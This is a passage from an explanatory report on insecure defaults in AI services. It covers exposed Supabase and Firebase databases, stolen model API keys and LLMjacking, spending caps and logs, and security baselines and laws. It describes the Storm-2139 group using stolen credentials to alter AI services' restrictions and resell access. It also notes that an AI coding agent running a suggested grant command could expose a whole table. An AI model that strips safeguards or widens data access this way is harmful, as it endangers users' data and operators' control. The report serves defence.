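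Supabase's default was safe only for tables created in the dashboard. Moltbook's tables were probably not created there, since AI tools generally create tables with code. Supabase's email alerts did not prevent the exposure, though Wiz doesn't report whether Moltbook received any.

### A similar problem in Firebase

Google's Firebase, which also stores app data, has led to larger exposures. In January 2026, an independent researcher known as Harry found that the app Chat & Ask AI had exposed 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) attributes the leak to a well-known Firebase misconfiguration and says one common form is leaving the access rules public.

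404 Media adds that Firebase, by default, makes it easy for anyone to become an "authenticated" user. A developer who limits access to authenticated users may wrongly think this keeps strangers out. This permissive default contributed to the leak, but the developer was still responsible for the rules on what authenticated users could see.

The app's maker, Codeway, fixed the problem within hours of Harry's report on 20 January. Harry then scanned 200 iPhone apps and found the same weakness in 103, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*. The apps Harry chose may not be typical, but the result suggests that the mistake was common.

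### Supabase changes its default

On 28 April 2026, three months after the Moltbook incident, Supabase (2026) announced that it would stop giving new tables automatic grants. It reasoned that a person used to review each change to a database and turn on row-level security, whereas AI agents and scripts now create many tables that nobody checks. Under the new default, the Data API can't use a table until someone explicitly grants access.

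Supabase began applying this default to new projects on 30 May. Its programmers made the same change to their command-line tool, according to a June note reproduced by Coveralls (2026), a site that tracks software tests. Supabase planned to extend the default to existing projects on 30 October, but its security guide still describes automatic grants on those projects. Existing tables keep their access in any case, so a developer who left one open before the change still has to close it.

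The new default also leaves row-level security unchanged. When an app tries to use a table without a grant, the error message includes the exact command that would grant access, which Supabase added so that AI coding agents could correct their own mistakes. But if the table has no row-level security, an agent that runs only that command can make the whole table readable to everyone. Supabase tells developers to grant access, turn on row-level security and write its rules together, and offers instructions for AI agents that include the grants step.

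Many apps built with AI still leave data exposed. In September, *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу* (Antipov, 2026) reported that researchers had found more than 16,000 with unprotected Supabase databases. In November, *Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026) described an analysis of 159,041 apps made with Lovable, a tool for building software without writing code. About 4,000 of them, or 2.5%, were leaking private data such as passport scans. Neither count shows that Supabase's new default failed, because the apps may have been built before it took effect.

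### What outsiders are known to have taken

Wiz and Cybernews showed what a stranger could have read, but reported no evidence that criminals had taken the data from Microsoft, DeepSeek, Moltbook or 302.ai. As with Bleeding Llama, this is weak reassurance, because the owners may not have kept logs. Wiz and another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, independently found Moltbook's open database within days, so an attacker could have found it too.

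Outsiders sometimes take data from open storage. In July 2025, the dating-safety app Tea confirmed that someone had accessed about 72,000 of its users' images, including 13,000 selfies and identity documents. The images came from an old, unprotected Firebase bucket, according to *Official statement from Tea on their data leak* (Willison, 2025). Tea is not an AI service, but AI services use the same kind of storage.

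A November 2026 study by the security company Dragos found direct evidence that outsiders misuse material from AI prompts. Its researchers, led by HD Moore, sent about two million prompts to AI services between July and November. Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, explains that each prompt contained a different fake secret, such as a key to an empty Amazon account, and went to only one provider. If anyone used a secret, the researchers could tell which provider had received it.

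*Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that outsiders opened some of the planted web addresses and used some of the Amazon keys. Dragos found evidence that attackers had compromised three providers without the providers' knowledge, and that companies reselling access to models had looked at customers' prompts without authorisation. The study traced leaks to providers and not to particular settings, so it can't show how many began with an open bucket or database. It shows that anyone who obtains a password or key from a stored conversation can use it, so an exposed chat log endangers other systems as well as the user's privacy.

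## API keys, spending limits and logs

The last choice on the furniture firm's list was about the API key its chatbot uses to call a larger model. Anyone who obtains the key can run that model at the firm's expense without access to the firm's machine.

### Why thieves want keys

Model providers charge by use, so someone who steals a key can use the models for free or sell that access to others. Some keys also give access to data, such as documents the owner has uploaded for the model to consult.

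A typical model key is a bearer credential, so the provider accepts requests from anyone who includes it. It works from any computer and often has no expiry date. Amazon's general-purpose keys are safer in one respect, because a program signs each request with the secret and never sends the secret. Amazon's newer keys for Bedrock lack this protection, as Wiz noted in *A new type of long-lived key on AWS*. The program sends the whole key in every request, though over an encrypted connection.

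A stolen short-lived credential is as useful to a thief as a long-lived one, but only for hours. Amazon's short-term Bedrock keys last at most 12 hours and work only in the region where the user generated them, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock API keys work*. AWS recommends long-term keys only for trying out Bedrock.

OpenAI and Anthropic offer workload identity federation, in which a program proves its identity through a service the customer already trusts, such as Amazon's or Google's cloud, and exchanges the proof for a temporary token. The customer then has no model API key to lose. Anthropic's *Authentication* warns that a permanent secret earlier in the chain, such as a cloud key that lets its holder obtain these proofs, can still undermine the arrangement.

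### LLMjacking

The security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking for using someone's access to a large language model (LLM) without permission. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) described attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to reach the models in their victims' accounts. Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reported that attacks had increased and that victims were discussing them on social media. Strangers who use an open model server take computing power in much the same way, but without needing a credential.

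In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a US federal court in Virginia as part of its legal action against a group it calls Storm-2139. It later named four of them, whom it places in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, members of the group used customers' exposed credentials to enter accounts with AI services, altered what the services would do, and resold access to them.

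Microsoft divides the group into three roles. Creators wrote the tools, providers adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and users made the images, many of which were sexual images of celebrities. The users wanted a model without its usual restrictions as well as free computing power, and they misused an account in somebody else's name.

The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group relied on. Microsoft's claims about the group are a plaintiff's allegations, and it gives no figure for its customers' losses. One email to Microsoft's lawyers described a service with more than 3,500 users and possible thefts of millions of dollars, but Microsoft suspects that group members sent several such emails to try to blame each other.

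In February 2026, a thief used a Gemini API key belonging to three developers in Mexico, who normally spent $180 a month. The thief ran up $82,314.44 in charges in 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware. Google had not offered to reduce the bill when Maruccia reported the case in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*. One of the developers posted the figures on Reddit, and the reports do not establish how the thief got the key.

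### What a new key allows

The defaults for new keys differ between the main providers, but none of these three restricts where a key works unless the customer asks:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | No end date unless the creator or an administrator sets one | Creator must choose, from 3 hours to "Never" | Older keys keep working for years |
| Scope | All permissions | Creator chooses one workspace or all those the key's owner can use | Gemini only, for keys made in Google AI Studio |
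| Network | Any address, unless the customer lists allowed ones | Any address, unless the customer lists allowed ones | Any address, unless the customer adds a restriction |
| Spending | Monthly limit set by OpenAI; customer's own hard limit is off | Customer can set a monthly cap for each workspace | Monthly cap set by Google; customer can add a lower one for each project |

OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* strongly recommends an expiry date, but keys don't expire by default unless someone sets a date or an administrator enforces a maximum lifetime. OpenAI's *Assign API Key Permissions* lists "All" as the default permission level, although a chatbot that only answers questions needs much less. Under Mistral AI's *API key expiration policy*, limits on key lifetime are also off until an administrator enables them, and they don't affect existing keys.

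Anthropic requires anyone creating an API key to choose its lifetime, so keys are not permanent by default. "Never" is an option unless the organisation has set a maximum. Newer keys are tied to a person or a service account and stop working when their owner leaves the organisation, while the older type belongs to a workspace and keeps working after its creator leaves.

The creator of a long-term Amazon Bedrock key can set it to expire after 1 to 365 days, after a custom period, or never. AWS's *API keys for Amazon Bedrock* labels the last option "not recommended". Most applications need only permission to call a model, but when Wiz examined these keys in 2025, the console gave each one a policy with "limited" in its name that granted more than half of all Bedrock permissions. The policy even allowed the holder to delete guardrails, the filters that block unwanted requests and answers.

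Microsoft also uses API keys for authentication by default, though it recommends Entra ID. KodeKloud, a training company, reports that every new Azure OpenAI resource accepts a shared key from anywhere on the internet until the customer disables keys or public network access.

### How publishable Google keys became Gemini keys

For more than a decade, Google told developers that certain API keys were not secrets. A website that shows a Google map carries such a key in its code, where it tells Google which customer's project to bill. In February 2026, Truffle Security, a company that makes software for finding leaked secrets, reported that some of these published keys also worked with Gemini. Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, explains how this happened:

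1. A developer creates a key for a map and publishes it, following Google's instructions. The key has the default setting, "Unrestricted".
2. Months or years later, a colleague enables the Gemini API in the same Google Cloud project to try something out.
3. The published key now works with Gemini too, and Google sends no warning.

The key's "unrestricted" setting had always allowed access to every service enabled in the project, and the colleague did not change it. While the project contained only public services such as maps, the setting posed little risk beyond extra charges. Once Gemini was enabled, the same setting gave strangers access to a paid model and any files the project's owner had uploaded to it. If the default had been a list of named services, the key would have worked only for maps until someone added Gemini to the list.

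Leon classifies the fault as an insecure default (CWE-1188) combined with a wrongly assigned privilege. Calling it a misconfiguration would blame developers who had followed Google's instructions.

Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 working keys with this problem. Their owners included banks, security companies and recruitment firms. One key had been on a Google product's public website since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. When the researchers tried that key, the Gemini API returned its list of models.

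The mechanism is well established, because Google accepted the report and then changed its system. The count relies on Truffle Security's own scan, although Google asked for the full list and began blocking the keys. ThaiCERT's *Thousands of Publicly Exposed Google Cloud API Keys Risk Unauthorized Access* (2026) repeats the number without independent verification. The count probably understates the problem, since the archive covers only part of the web. It measures how many keys could reach Gemini, but not how many had uploaded files behind them or how many thieves had used.

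Google first replied on 25 November 2025, four days after the report, that the behaviour was intended. It reclassified the report as a bug on 2 December, after the researchers had shown it keys from Google's own websites. The main fix came on 19 June 2026, 210 days after the report, when the Gemini API stopped accepting unrestricted keys.

Google is replacing its older type of API key with the "auth key", which acts as a particular service account and works only with Gemini by default. Tech Dev Notes (2026) reproduces Google's plan to reject all the older keys from September 2026. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) reports that Google now requires at least one restriction on any new key created in its cloud console.

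Google's notice about the June change offered two remedies, and the first was to restrict the existing key to Gemini. This was sound if the key had never left the owner's server. If the key was already on a public web page, restricting it would have preserved the access that the owner needed to remove, and only a new key would solve the problem.

Some API key owners learned of the misuse from their bills. *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum, describes a $14,000 charge to a family tyre shop in Brazil nine days before the June deadline. In *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, another customer traces about $19,000 in charges to a Maps key created in November 2018. Truffle Security also heard from a Canadian business with a $10,000 bill and a developer who reported a $1 million bill. These accounts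 come from the victims themselves, and disputed charges may later be reduced or cancelled.

### Disabling leaked keys automatically

A provider that finds a customer's key exposed in public can warn the customer or disable the key. On 16 June 2024, Google began disabling exposed long-lived service account keys by default. *Automatically disabling leaked service account keys* (Liu and Martucci, 2024) explains that Google works with sites such as GitHub and GitLab to detect exposed keys, then disables them and notifies the project's owners and security contacts.

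The default covers existing customers as well as new ones, unlike Google's rules on default accounts. An organisation's administrators can opt out by setting a policy to WAIT_FOR_ABUSE. Google still sends the warning, but disables the key only if somebody uses it in a way that harms Google Cloud. Google allows this because disabling a key also stops the customer's own programs that use it. An administrator who opts out risks someone else finding the key before staff read the warning and replace it. Liu and Martucci say that criminals search for leaked keys automatically.

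Amazon was slower to start detecting exposed Bedrock keys. Wiz saw some in public GitHub repositories within two weeks of the keys' launch, and Amazon had added them to its own detection system by 1 August 2025. When Amazon finds an exposed key, it attaches a policy that limits what the key's user can do, opens a support case and emails the account's owner.

Neither system helps when a thief steals a key from a private place and keeps it private, as the intruders at the AI providers in the Dragos study presumably did. The customer then has to rely on spending limits and logs.

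### Caps and alerts

An alert notifies the customer when spending passes a set amount, while a hard cap makes the provider refuse further requests. The two are easy to confuse, and OpenAI has offered both under similar names. In May 2024, it introduced project limits that rejected requests once a project reached its budget (Willison, 2024). OpenAI later turned those limits into notifications. In *Project limits not being respected*, a customer who had expected a cap describes learning this from OpenAI's support staff. Torii (2026), which sells subscription management software, dates the return of hard caps to 22 July 2026.

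Today an OpenAI customer enters a monthly amount and has to switch on "Enforce a hard limit" separately. OpenAI's *Spend limits* warns that a hard limit can interrupt a working service and that spending may slightly exceed the limit because enforcement takes time.

Google caps monthly spending by default. According to Google's *Billing*, the maximum is $250 on the first paid tier, $2,000 on the second, and between $20,000 and $100,000 or more on the third. New customers also generally pay in advance, so they can't spend more than their balance. Google recommends automatic top-ups to avoid interruptions, but these remove the limit set by the balance unless the customer also caps the monthly total.

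A customer reaches the third tier once it has paid $1,000 and 30 days have passed since its first payment, and spending on any Google Cloud product counts. A firm with an old map key that has paid for maps since 2018 and never used Gemini could therefore start with a Gemini cap of at least $20,000. To get a lower cap, it would have to set one on its own project.

Spending caps can also block requests before the limit is reached. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a Gemini user reports that Google refused requests for about 15 hours while the account showed spending of ¥9,089. Somebody running a shop's chatbot may reasonably fear such an outage more than a theft they have never experienced.

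### What the platforms record

On Amazon's and Google's platforms, the log of calls is separate from the log of prompts and answers.

Amazon Bedrock logs calls by default. Customers can view recent calls without setting anything up, but they have to configure longer storage themselves, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*. For prompts and answers, however, "Model invocation logging is disabled by default", according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. Even when enabled, it covers only one of Bedrock's two addresses for calling models. A firm that moves its chatbot to the newer address, bedrock-mantle, loses its record of prompts and answers unless it makes its own.

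Google's platform doesn't log prompts and answers by default, according to Google Cloud's *Log and share requests and responses*, and the customer also has to turn on the log that shows who called a model. That log has two gaps, according to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*. If several programs share a standard API key, the log attributes all their calls to one service account, so only the caller's network address helps to distinguish them. Calls made with a simplified "express mode" key leave no such log that the customer can see.

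A provider may keep its own copy of prompts even if the customer's log is off. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, quotes terms that allow Google to store prompts for up to 90 days in some cases, and to log every prompt to certain advanced models for 30 days. Google uses these records to find misuse, and the customer can't search them.

There are good reasons not to log prompts by default, since the log can leak, as DeepSeek's did, and storage costs money. Detecting a stolen key rarely requires the text, because a thief usually stands out by the number of calls, their origin or the choice of model. A log of calls without prompts would therefore reveal most thefts with little loss of privacy. The owner does need the text to find out what the thief produced, which could matter a great deal if it resembled Storm-2139's images.

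Google also lets customers log only a fraction of requests. If the platform picks one request in a hundred at random, the chance of recording at least one of a thief's *n* requests is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is more than 99.99% for 1,000 requests but only 18% for 20. Sampling is therefore likely to record someone running up a huge bill, but will probably miss someone who fetches only a few files.

### One stolen key over a weekend

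Suppose a thief starts using the furniture firm's stolen key at 20:00 on a Friday. The chatbot normally costs $4 a day, and the firm has spent $40 so far this month. The thief spends $400 an hour, less than a quarter of the average rate in the Mexican case. Nobody is in the office until 09:00 on Monday, 61 hours later, but one employee reads her email at 08:00 on Saturday. The provider's spending figures are ten minutes behind, about the longest delay Google describes for its project caps.

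| Firm's settings | Theft ends | Thief's charges | Chatbot out of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap or alert | Monday, 09:00 | $24,400 | Briefly, while staff replace the key |
| Alert at $200 | Saturday, 08:00 | $4,800 | Briefly, while staff replace the key |
| Hard cap at $300 | Friday, 20:49 | About $327 | About 60 hours |
| Both | Friday, 20:49 | About $327 | About 11 hours |

The alert goes out at 20:34 on Friday, but the thief keeps spending until somebody acts on it. If the employee doesn't check her email until Monday, the firm loses the full $24,400. With a cap, the thief spends the remaining $260 in 39 minutes and another $67 before the provider's usage figures update. The chatbot then stops too, and the alert mainly lets somebody find out sooner. The employee has to replace the key before raising the cap, or the thief will start spending again.

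The provider's delay in enforcing a cap can matter more than the size of the cap. The owner of the Brazilian tyre shop's account wrote that billing data took ten hours to appear. If enforcement were that slow here, the thief would spend $4,260 despite a $300 cap. A provider's own cap of $20,000 would not take effect until late Sunday evening.

Settings unrelated to billing would also have limited the theft. A credential that expired after 12 hours would have kept the charges to $4,800 or less, even if nobody was monitoring them. If the firm had allowed only its server's address to use the key, the provider would have refused the thief's first request from any other address.

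## Baselines and laws that require secure settings

No rule required the furniture firm or its provider to cap the firm's spending or restrict its key. A baseline is a published or enforced list of settings that a system must have. Several baselines now cover AI systems, but most are voluntary, and the broadest law on safe defaults does not fully apply until December 2027.

### From a written rule to a setting

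Organisations apply a baseline through written rules, automated checks, preventive policies and repeated scans. For example, the furniture firm might adopt the rule "no model endpoint is public", meaning that strangers on the internet cannot connect to any address where a model takes requests.

CISA writes its cloud baselines as single sentences, each with an identifier, the word "SHALL" and a due date. Following that style, the firm might write, "Model endpoints SHALL NOT accept connections from the public internet." It then has to decide what the rule covers. Customers must be able to open the chatbot's web page, but the model server can be private because only the website's own program needs to contact it. Adding a password to the model server would not satisfy the rule, because the server would still accept connections from the internet. The larger model on the managed platform is harder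 to classify because its address belongs to the provider and is reachable from the internet. The firm has to exempt it or require a private connection.

An automated check translates the rule into settings that a program can read. The firm's check could look up the firewall rules for the machine with the model server and fail the machine if those rules let any address connect to port 11434. AWS publishes a sample report from a tool that runs 50 such checks on a customer's use of Bedrock, SageMaker and AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents.

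The sample report shows how much the results depend on the way a rule is translated into checks. The account has no private connection to Bedrock, which the tool records as "informational", with no action required. It also has no private connection to AgentCore, which the tool rates as high severity, to be fixed within seven days, although its other checks found no AgentCore runtimes, memories or gateways in the account. The check on SageMaker's internet access passed, but the account had no notebooks, models or running endpoints to test. Adding a private connection does not necessarily close the public route, so an account could pass the Bedrock check and still break the firm's rule.

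A preventive policy makes the cloud provider reject any change that would break the rule. If a firm's policy forbids opening port 11434 to every address, an employee who tries it gets an error message, and the server is never exposed. Google's enforced baseline for new customers works this way. The policy also blocks people who have a good reason to make the change, so somebody has to handle exceptions.

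Settings can also *drift*, or move away from the baseline after they are approved. An employee might open a port for an afternoon's test and forget to close it. Repeated scans can detect such changes. If an exposure is equally likely to begin at any time and lasts until the next scan, its average length is half the scanning interval, or about six weeks with quarterly scans and 12 hours with daily ones. Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoy received its first probes within hours, so even daily scans would often come too late to prevent a probe.

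Each method misses some cases:

| What happens | Check of firewall settings | Policy on firewall changes | Outside scan of the firm's addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee tries to open port 11434 to everyone | Nothing to find, because the policy refused the change | Refuses the change | Nothing to find |
| The port was already open when the policy began | Finds it | Leaves it open | Finds it |
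| A proxy on the web port forwards visitors to the model server | Misses it, because port 11434 is closed | Allows it | Finds it only if the scan sends model requests to the web port |
| A tunnel gives the model server a public address elsewhere | Misses it | Allows it | Misses it, because the address belongs to the tunnel company |

To catch the tunnel, the firm would have to inspect the programs running on the machine or restrict its outgoing connections.

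### What the main documents ask for

The best-known government advice is *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and allied agencies. It recommends requiring authentication and authorisation for any API that an AI system exposes. It also recommends monitoring configuration settings for unauthorised changes, which is a form of drift scanning.

On 30 April 2026, NSA (2026) and five other agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. According to the news site TechInformed, the guidance warns organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and advises them to begin with low-risk tasks. The default identity of a Vertex AI agent can read every file in a project's storage, which is hard to reconcile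 with that advice.

ETSI, a European standards body, has turned similar principles into a formal standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). It assigns duties to developers, to the operators who deploy a system and to those who control its data. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

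The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still drafting its equivalent, a series of *overlays*. Each overlay selects controls from NIST's large catalogue of security controls and adapts them for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes the project, which had "Securing AI Systems" in its name until NIST renamed it in October 2026 to comply with an executive order on terminology. The most detailed text so far is an outline for predictive AI, such as software that screens job applicants. NIST (2026) planned to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. At the start of December, its project page still listed only a concept paper and the outline. The volumes on generative AI and agents, which would cover the furniture firm's chatbot, come later in the series.

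The table gives examples of what each document asks for.

| Setting | Allied agencies' guidance | ETSI standard | NIST outline | AWS sample checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network access | Authentication and authorisation for exposed APIs | Operators and developers assess access controls and choose measures for APIs | Boundary controls against leaks of models and training data | Private connections to Amazon's AI services |
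| Identity | No broad or unrestricted access for agents | Only the permissions the system needs | Separate identities for each service; narrow service accounts | Roles with full access; unused permissions; root access on notebooks |
| Storage | No broad access for agents to sensitive data | Protection of sensitive data from unauthorised access | Protection of stored information | Encryption of models, logs and jobs |
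| Keys | Encrypted connections for API traffic, which carries the keys | Nothing specific | Left to a general baseline that NIST assumes is in place | No check of API keys |
| Logs | Inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors | System and user actions | Event logging and real-time monitoring | Whether call logs and prompt logs are on |
| Status | Advice, published in April 2024 and April 2026 | Adopted on 8 December 2025 | Discussion draft of January 2026 | Optional tool |

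The ETSI standard uses the word "shall" throughout, but most of its provisions leave the choice of settings to the organisation. For example, developers and operators must "identify appropriate measures to secure APIs". An auditor could ask whether the furniture firm had done this, but could not fail the firm for having port 11434 open if it had judged that appropriate. One provision applies directly to defaults, requiring organisations to address the security risks that arise whenever they introduce or change a configuration option. A developer who adds a feature like Ray's token would therefore have to consider what happens when it is off.

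NIST's outline is more specific about identity. It suggests only that organisations "consider" giving "unique, non-shared identities" to training pipelines, services that run models and the programs that monitor them, and limiting each service account to specific data and computing resources. Google's default agent account would not meet that suggestion, because a project's agents share it.

The AWS checks are the only ones in the table that name particular settings, so a customer can act on a failed check without having to interpret it. They cover three Amazon services, but not a model server on a rented machine. Each result applies only to the moment the check runs, so the customer must repeat the checks to detect drift.

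API keys receive the least attention. Neither the ETSI standard nor the AWS checks set a maximum lifetime or a spending limit for them, though a stolen key cost the developers in Mexico more than $82,000 in two days.

### BOD 25-01 binds US agencies

In the United States, the strictest of these rules apply to federal agencies. CISA's *BOD 25-01*, issued in December 2024, is a binding operational directive, which federal civilian agencies must follow. It does not cover national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems.

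CISA's Binding Operational Directive 25-01 required US federal civilian agencies to list the cloud environments it covers by 21 February 2025, install CISA's assessment tools by 25 April and apply the mandatory settings by 20 June. Agencies must also keep reporting their results, either through an automated feed or manually every quarter. A new cloud environment must meet the baseline before the agency authorises its use.

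The directive combines written rules with automated checks and repeated scans, but it does not make the cloud provider block unsafe changes. An agency official can also accept the risk of departing from a mandatory setting if the work requires it, but the agency must then explain the departure in its reports to CISA.

In September 2025, CISA's list for the directive contained 51 required settings, all for the office software Microsoft 365. None concerned a service for running AI models, so an agency could have made a model endpoint public without violating the directive. Some settings still affect AI tools indirectly. One lets only administrators approve an application's access to an agency's data, so an employee can't connect an AI assistant to the agency's files without their approval. Another requires the file-sharing default to be "Specific People", which makes the agency responsible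 for the defaults its staff receive.

The directive automatically covers any other cloud product for which CISA publishes a final baseline, so CISA could extend these duties to managed AI platforms without a new law.

### FedRAMP asks providers for a guide

FedRAMP is the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies. Under an executive order, it now has configuration rules for the providers it certifies. FedRAMP's *Secure Configuration Guide* (2026) took effect on 1 March 2026, with a grace period that ended on 1 July.

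Each provider must give its customers a guide that explains how to secure the top-level administrator accounts that control their use of the service, and which describes the security settings that only those accounts can change. Most of the other provisions are recommendations. Providers should ship administrator and other privileged accounts with secure defaults, and let customers compare their settings with the recommended ones. They should also make the guide public and provide it in a form that software can read, so that an agency could turn it into an automated check without translating it by hand.

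A provider can therefore comply while leaving an unsafe default in place, as long as it explains the relevant setting. It may not have to explain the settings for model endpoints, because the mandatory part of the guide covers only settings reserved for top-level administrators, and ordinary project staff can often create an endpoint.

FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), part of the preview of its 2026 rules, says agencies must review the guides and configure the relevant settings. This is better than leaving agencies to discover the settings themselves, but it still relies on the customer to correct the provider's choices.

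### The EU puts the duty on the maker

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers to supply products "with a secure by default configuration" and to let customers reset a product to its original state. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree on a different configuration only for a product tailored to that customer. The Act applies to hardware and software sold in the EU, wherever the manufacturer is based.

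Other requirements in the same annex address weaknesses that have exposed AI servers. Products must:

- control access, for example through authentication
- limit the interfaces that outsiders can reach
- record relevant activity, unless the user opts out
- install security updates automatically by default, where this is applicable

A model server that accepts requests from anyone on the internet would probably not meet the first two requirements. However, the annex does not list safe values, and all of these requirements depend on the manufacturer's own risk assessment.

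Under the European Commission's guidance, versions of software that differ in their components, configuration or functions count as distinct products, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). So if a company sold a model server both as an installer that listens on 127.0.0.1 and as a container image that listens on 0.0.0.0, the installer's safe default would apparently not excuse the image's unsafe one.

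The Act is in force, but the duty to ship secure defaults applies only from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and weaknesses that attackers are exploiting, including in products already on the market. The duty on defaults generally applies to those older products only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them after December 2027. A new release does not automatically count as a substantial modification, so a program on sale today could keep an unsafe default for years.

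### How far the Act reaches hosted services

The Act covers products, and a service that people use over a network often doesn't count as one. In July 2025, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE complained in *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing solutions under the CRA* (2025) that manufacturers were still uncertain how far the law covered cloud systems.

The Commission answered with guidance on 27 July 2026, which is not legally binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains in Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* that software counts as a product if users obtain it and run it on their side. Software that runs elsewhere and that users merely access does not count, unless it supports a product. Such supporting services are called remote data processing, and they must pass three tests:

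1. The processing happens at a distance from the product.
2. The product could not perform one of its functions without it.
3. The manufacturer designed and developed it, or had someone do so under its responsibility.

Applied to hosted AI, the guidance gives roughly these results:

| Example | Does the Act require a secure default? |
|---|---|
| Model server that a company sells and the customer installs | Yes |
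| Managed AI platform that customers use over the network | Generally no |
| Phone app that depends on its maker's own hosted model | Yes, for the app and the hosted part |
| Phone app that calls another company's model | Yes for the app, no for the other company's service |
| Free model server that one person publishes without earning money from it | No |
| Free edition from a company that also sells a paid edition | Yes for the paid edition; lighter duties for the free one |

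The Act therefore leaves out most of the defaults on managed platforms, including the permissions of SageMaker's execution roles and the identity that Google gives to agents. NIS2, an EU directive on network security, does cover medium-sized and larger cloud providers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets out the security risk-management measures they must take. A provider's duty to manage risk is less direct than a manufacturer's duty to ship each product in a safe state, so a customer who receives an overly powerful service account may find it harder to identify a rule that the provider broke.

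The European Union allows any public or private organisation to set stricter requirements than the law does for the products it buys. A hospital could therefore refuse a model server that starts without authentication, even before December 2027.

### Should makers carry the duty?

The main argument for placing duties on makers is that operators tend to keep default settings, so one change by the maker can protect many of them. The European Union adds that users often lack the information to choose secure products. Competition can also discourage secure defaults, because a program that starts without a password is easier to try than a rival that requires one. A rule that applies to all makers removes that advantage.

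Manufacturers object to the cost, much of it from assessing and documenting a product rather than changing a default. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, worried that routine security fixes could trigger more compliance work. In *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026), it welcomed changes that reduce this risk. Updates that add no new risks and leave a product's purpose unchanged will not usually count as substantial modifications, and manufacturers can reuse a risk assessment for similar products.

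Cost does not excuse a manufacturer's unsafe default, however. Orrick reports that manufacturers may not base their assessment on cost, commercial strategy or their own tolerance for risk. The ETSI standard, by contrast, lets operators consider the cost of a control. The stricter test for manufacturers is reasonable because other people bear most of the harm from a manufacturer's unsafe default.

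A safer default can also break working systems, so Ray's developers are turning on authentication in stages. The Act reduces this problem by exempting most older products, and it does not forbid customers from choosing a less safe setting afterwards. BOD 25-01 covers existing systems but lets agencies explain exceptions. The Act's approach causes less disruption but leaves existing installations exposed.

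Volunteers who publish free software have a stronger complaint, because they earn nothing from it and a legal duty might persuade some of them to stop. The Act therefore excludes free software that nobody supplies commercially. Foundations and companies that support free software for commercial use are "stewards". They have lighter duties than manufacturers and cannot use the CE mark, the label that shows a product meets EU rules.

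This protects volunteers but leaves a large gap for hosted AI, since Ollama and Ray are both free. Whether their makers have the full duties depends on how they earn money. Charging for the software counts as commercial supply, and using it as a platform to sell other services can count too, but offering paid support separately does not. A company that builds a free component into a commercial product must check that component and make the whole product comply. Under the Act, a model server could therefore have a safe commercial edition while the free download keeps its open default.

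Checklists can also fall behind the products they cover. CISA's list required agencies to block contact with Skype users by 20 June 2025, more than six weeks after Microsoft closed Skype. That rule was harmless, but the list also lacked a rule for AI platforms, which agencies had started to use.

CISA's partial remedy is to drop any baseline from the directive if it fails to update it within a year. This removes stale rules, but it also removes the duty to keep settings that were still sound. FedRAMP leaves providers to write the advice, since they know first when a product changes, and recommends that they provide a history of it. The Cyber Resilience Act avoids the problem by not naming specific settings. Its general wording should outlast any particular product, but a manufacturer and a regulator could disagree about whether a container that listens on 0.0.0.0 is secure by default.

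## How governments and companies share threat information about AI systems

The Cyber Resilience Act's requirement for secure defaults will mostly affect products first sold after December 2027. Until then, someone who unknowingly runs an open server depends on someone else noticing it and passing on a warning. Threat intelligence sharing is the exchange of information on attacks, weaknesses and defences between organisations. Governments and companies built most of the channels for this exchange to handle flaws in code, which they track by CVE number. An insecure default often has no CVE number, so those channels may not cover it.

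### What organisations share, and where it stops

Organisations share signs of an attack, flaws in code, lists of exposed machines and advice on settings.

An *indicator* is a sign of an attack, such as the address of a malicious website or of a known attacker. The US government exchanges indicators with companies through a programme called Automated Indicator Sharing. To take part, a company signs an agreement, sets up a server and connects it to its security equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). The government's server then sends the company indicators in real time, and the company can send back its own.

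If Hammouchi and Lenzini had submitted the three IP addresses used to attack their imitation LiteLLM gateway, firewalls at every participating company could have blocked those addresses automatically. But blocking them would not have set a master key on a real gateway that lacked one, so that gateway would still have accepted the same request from a fourth address.

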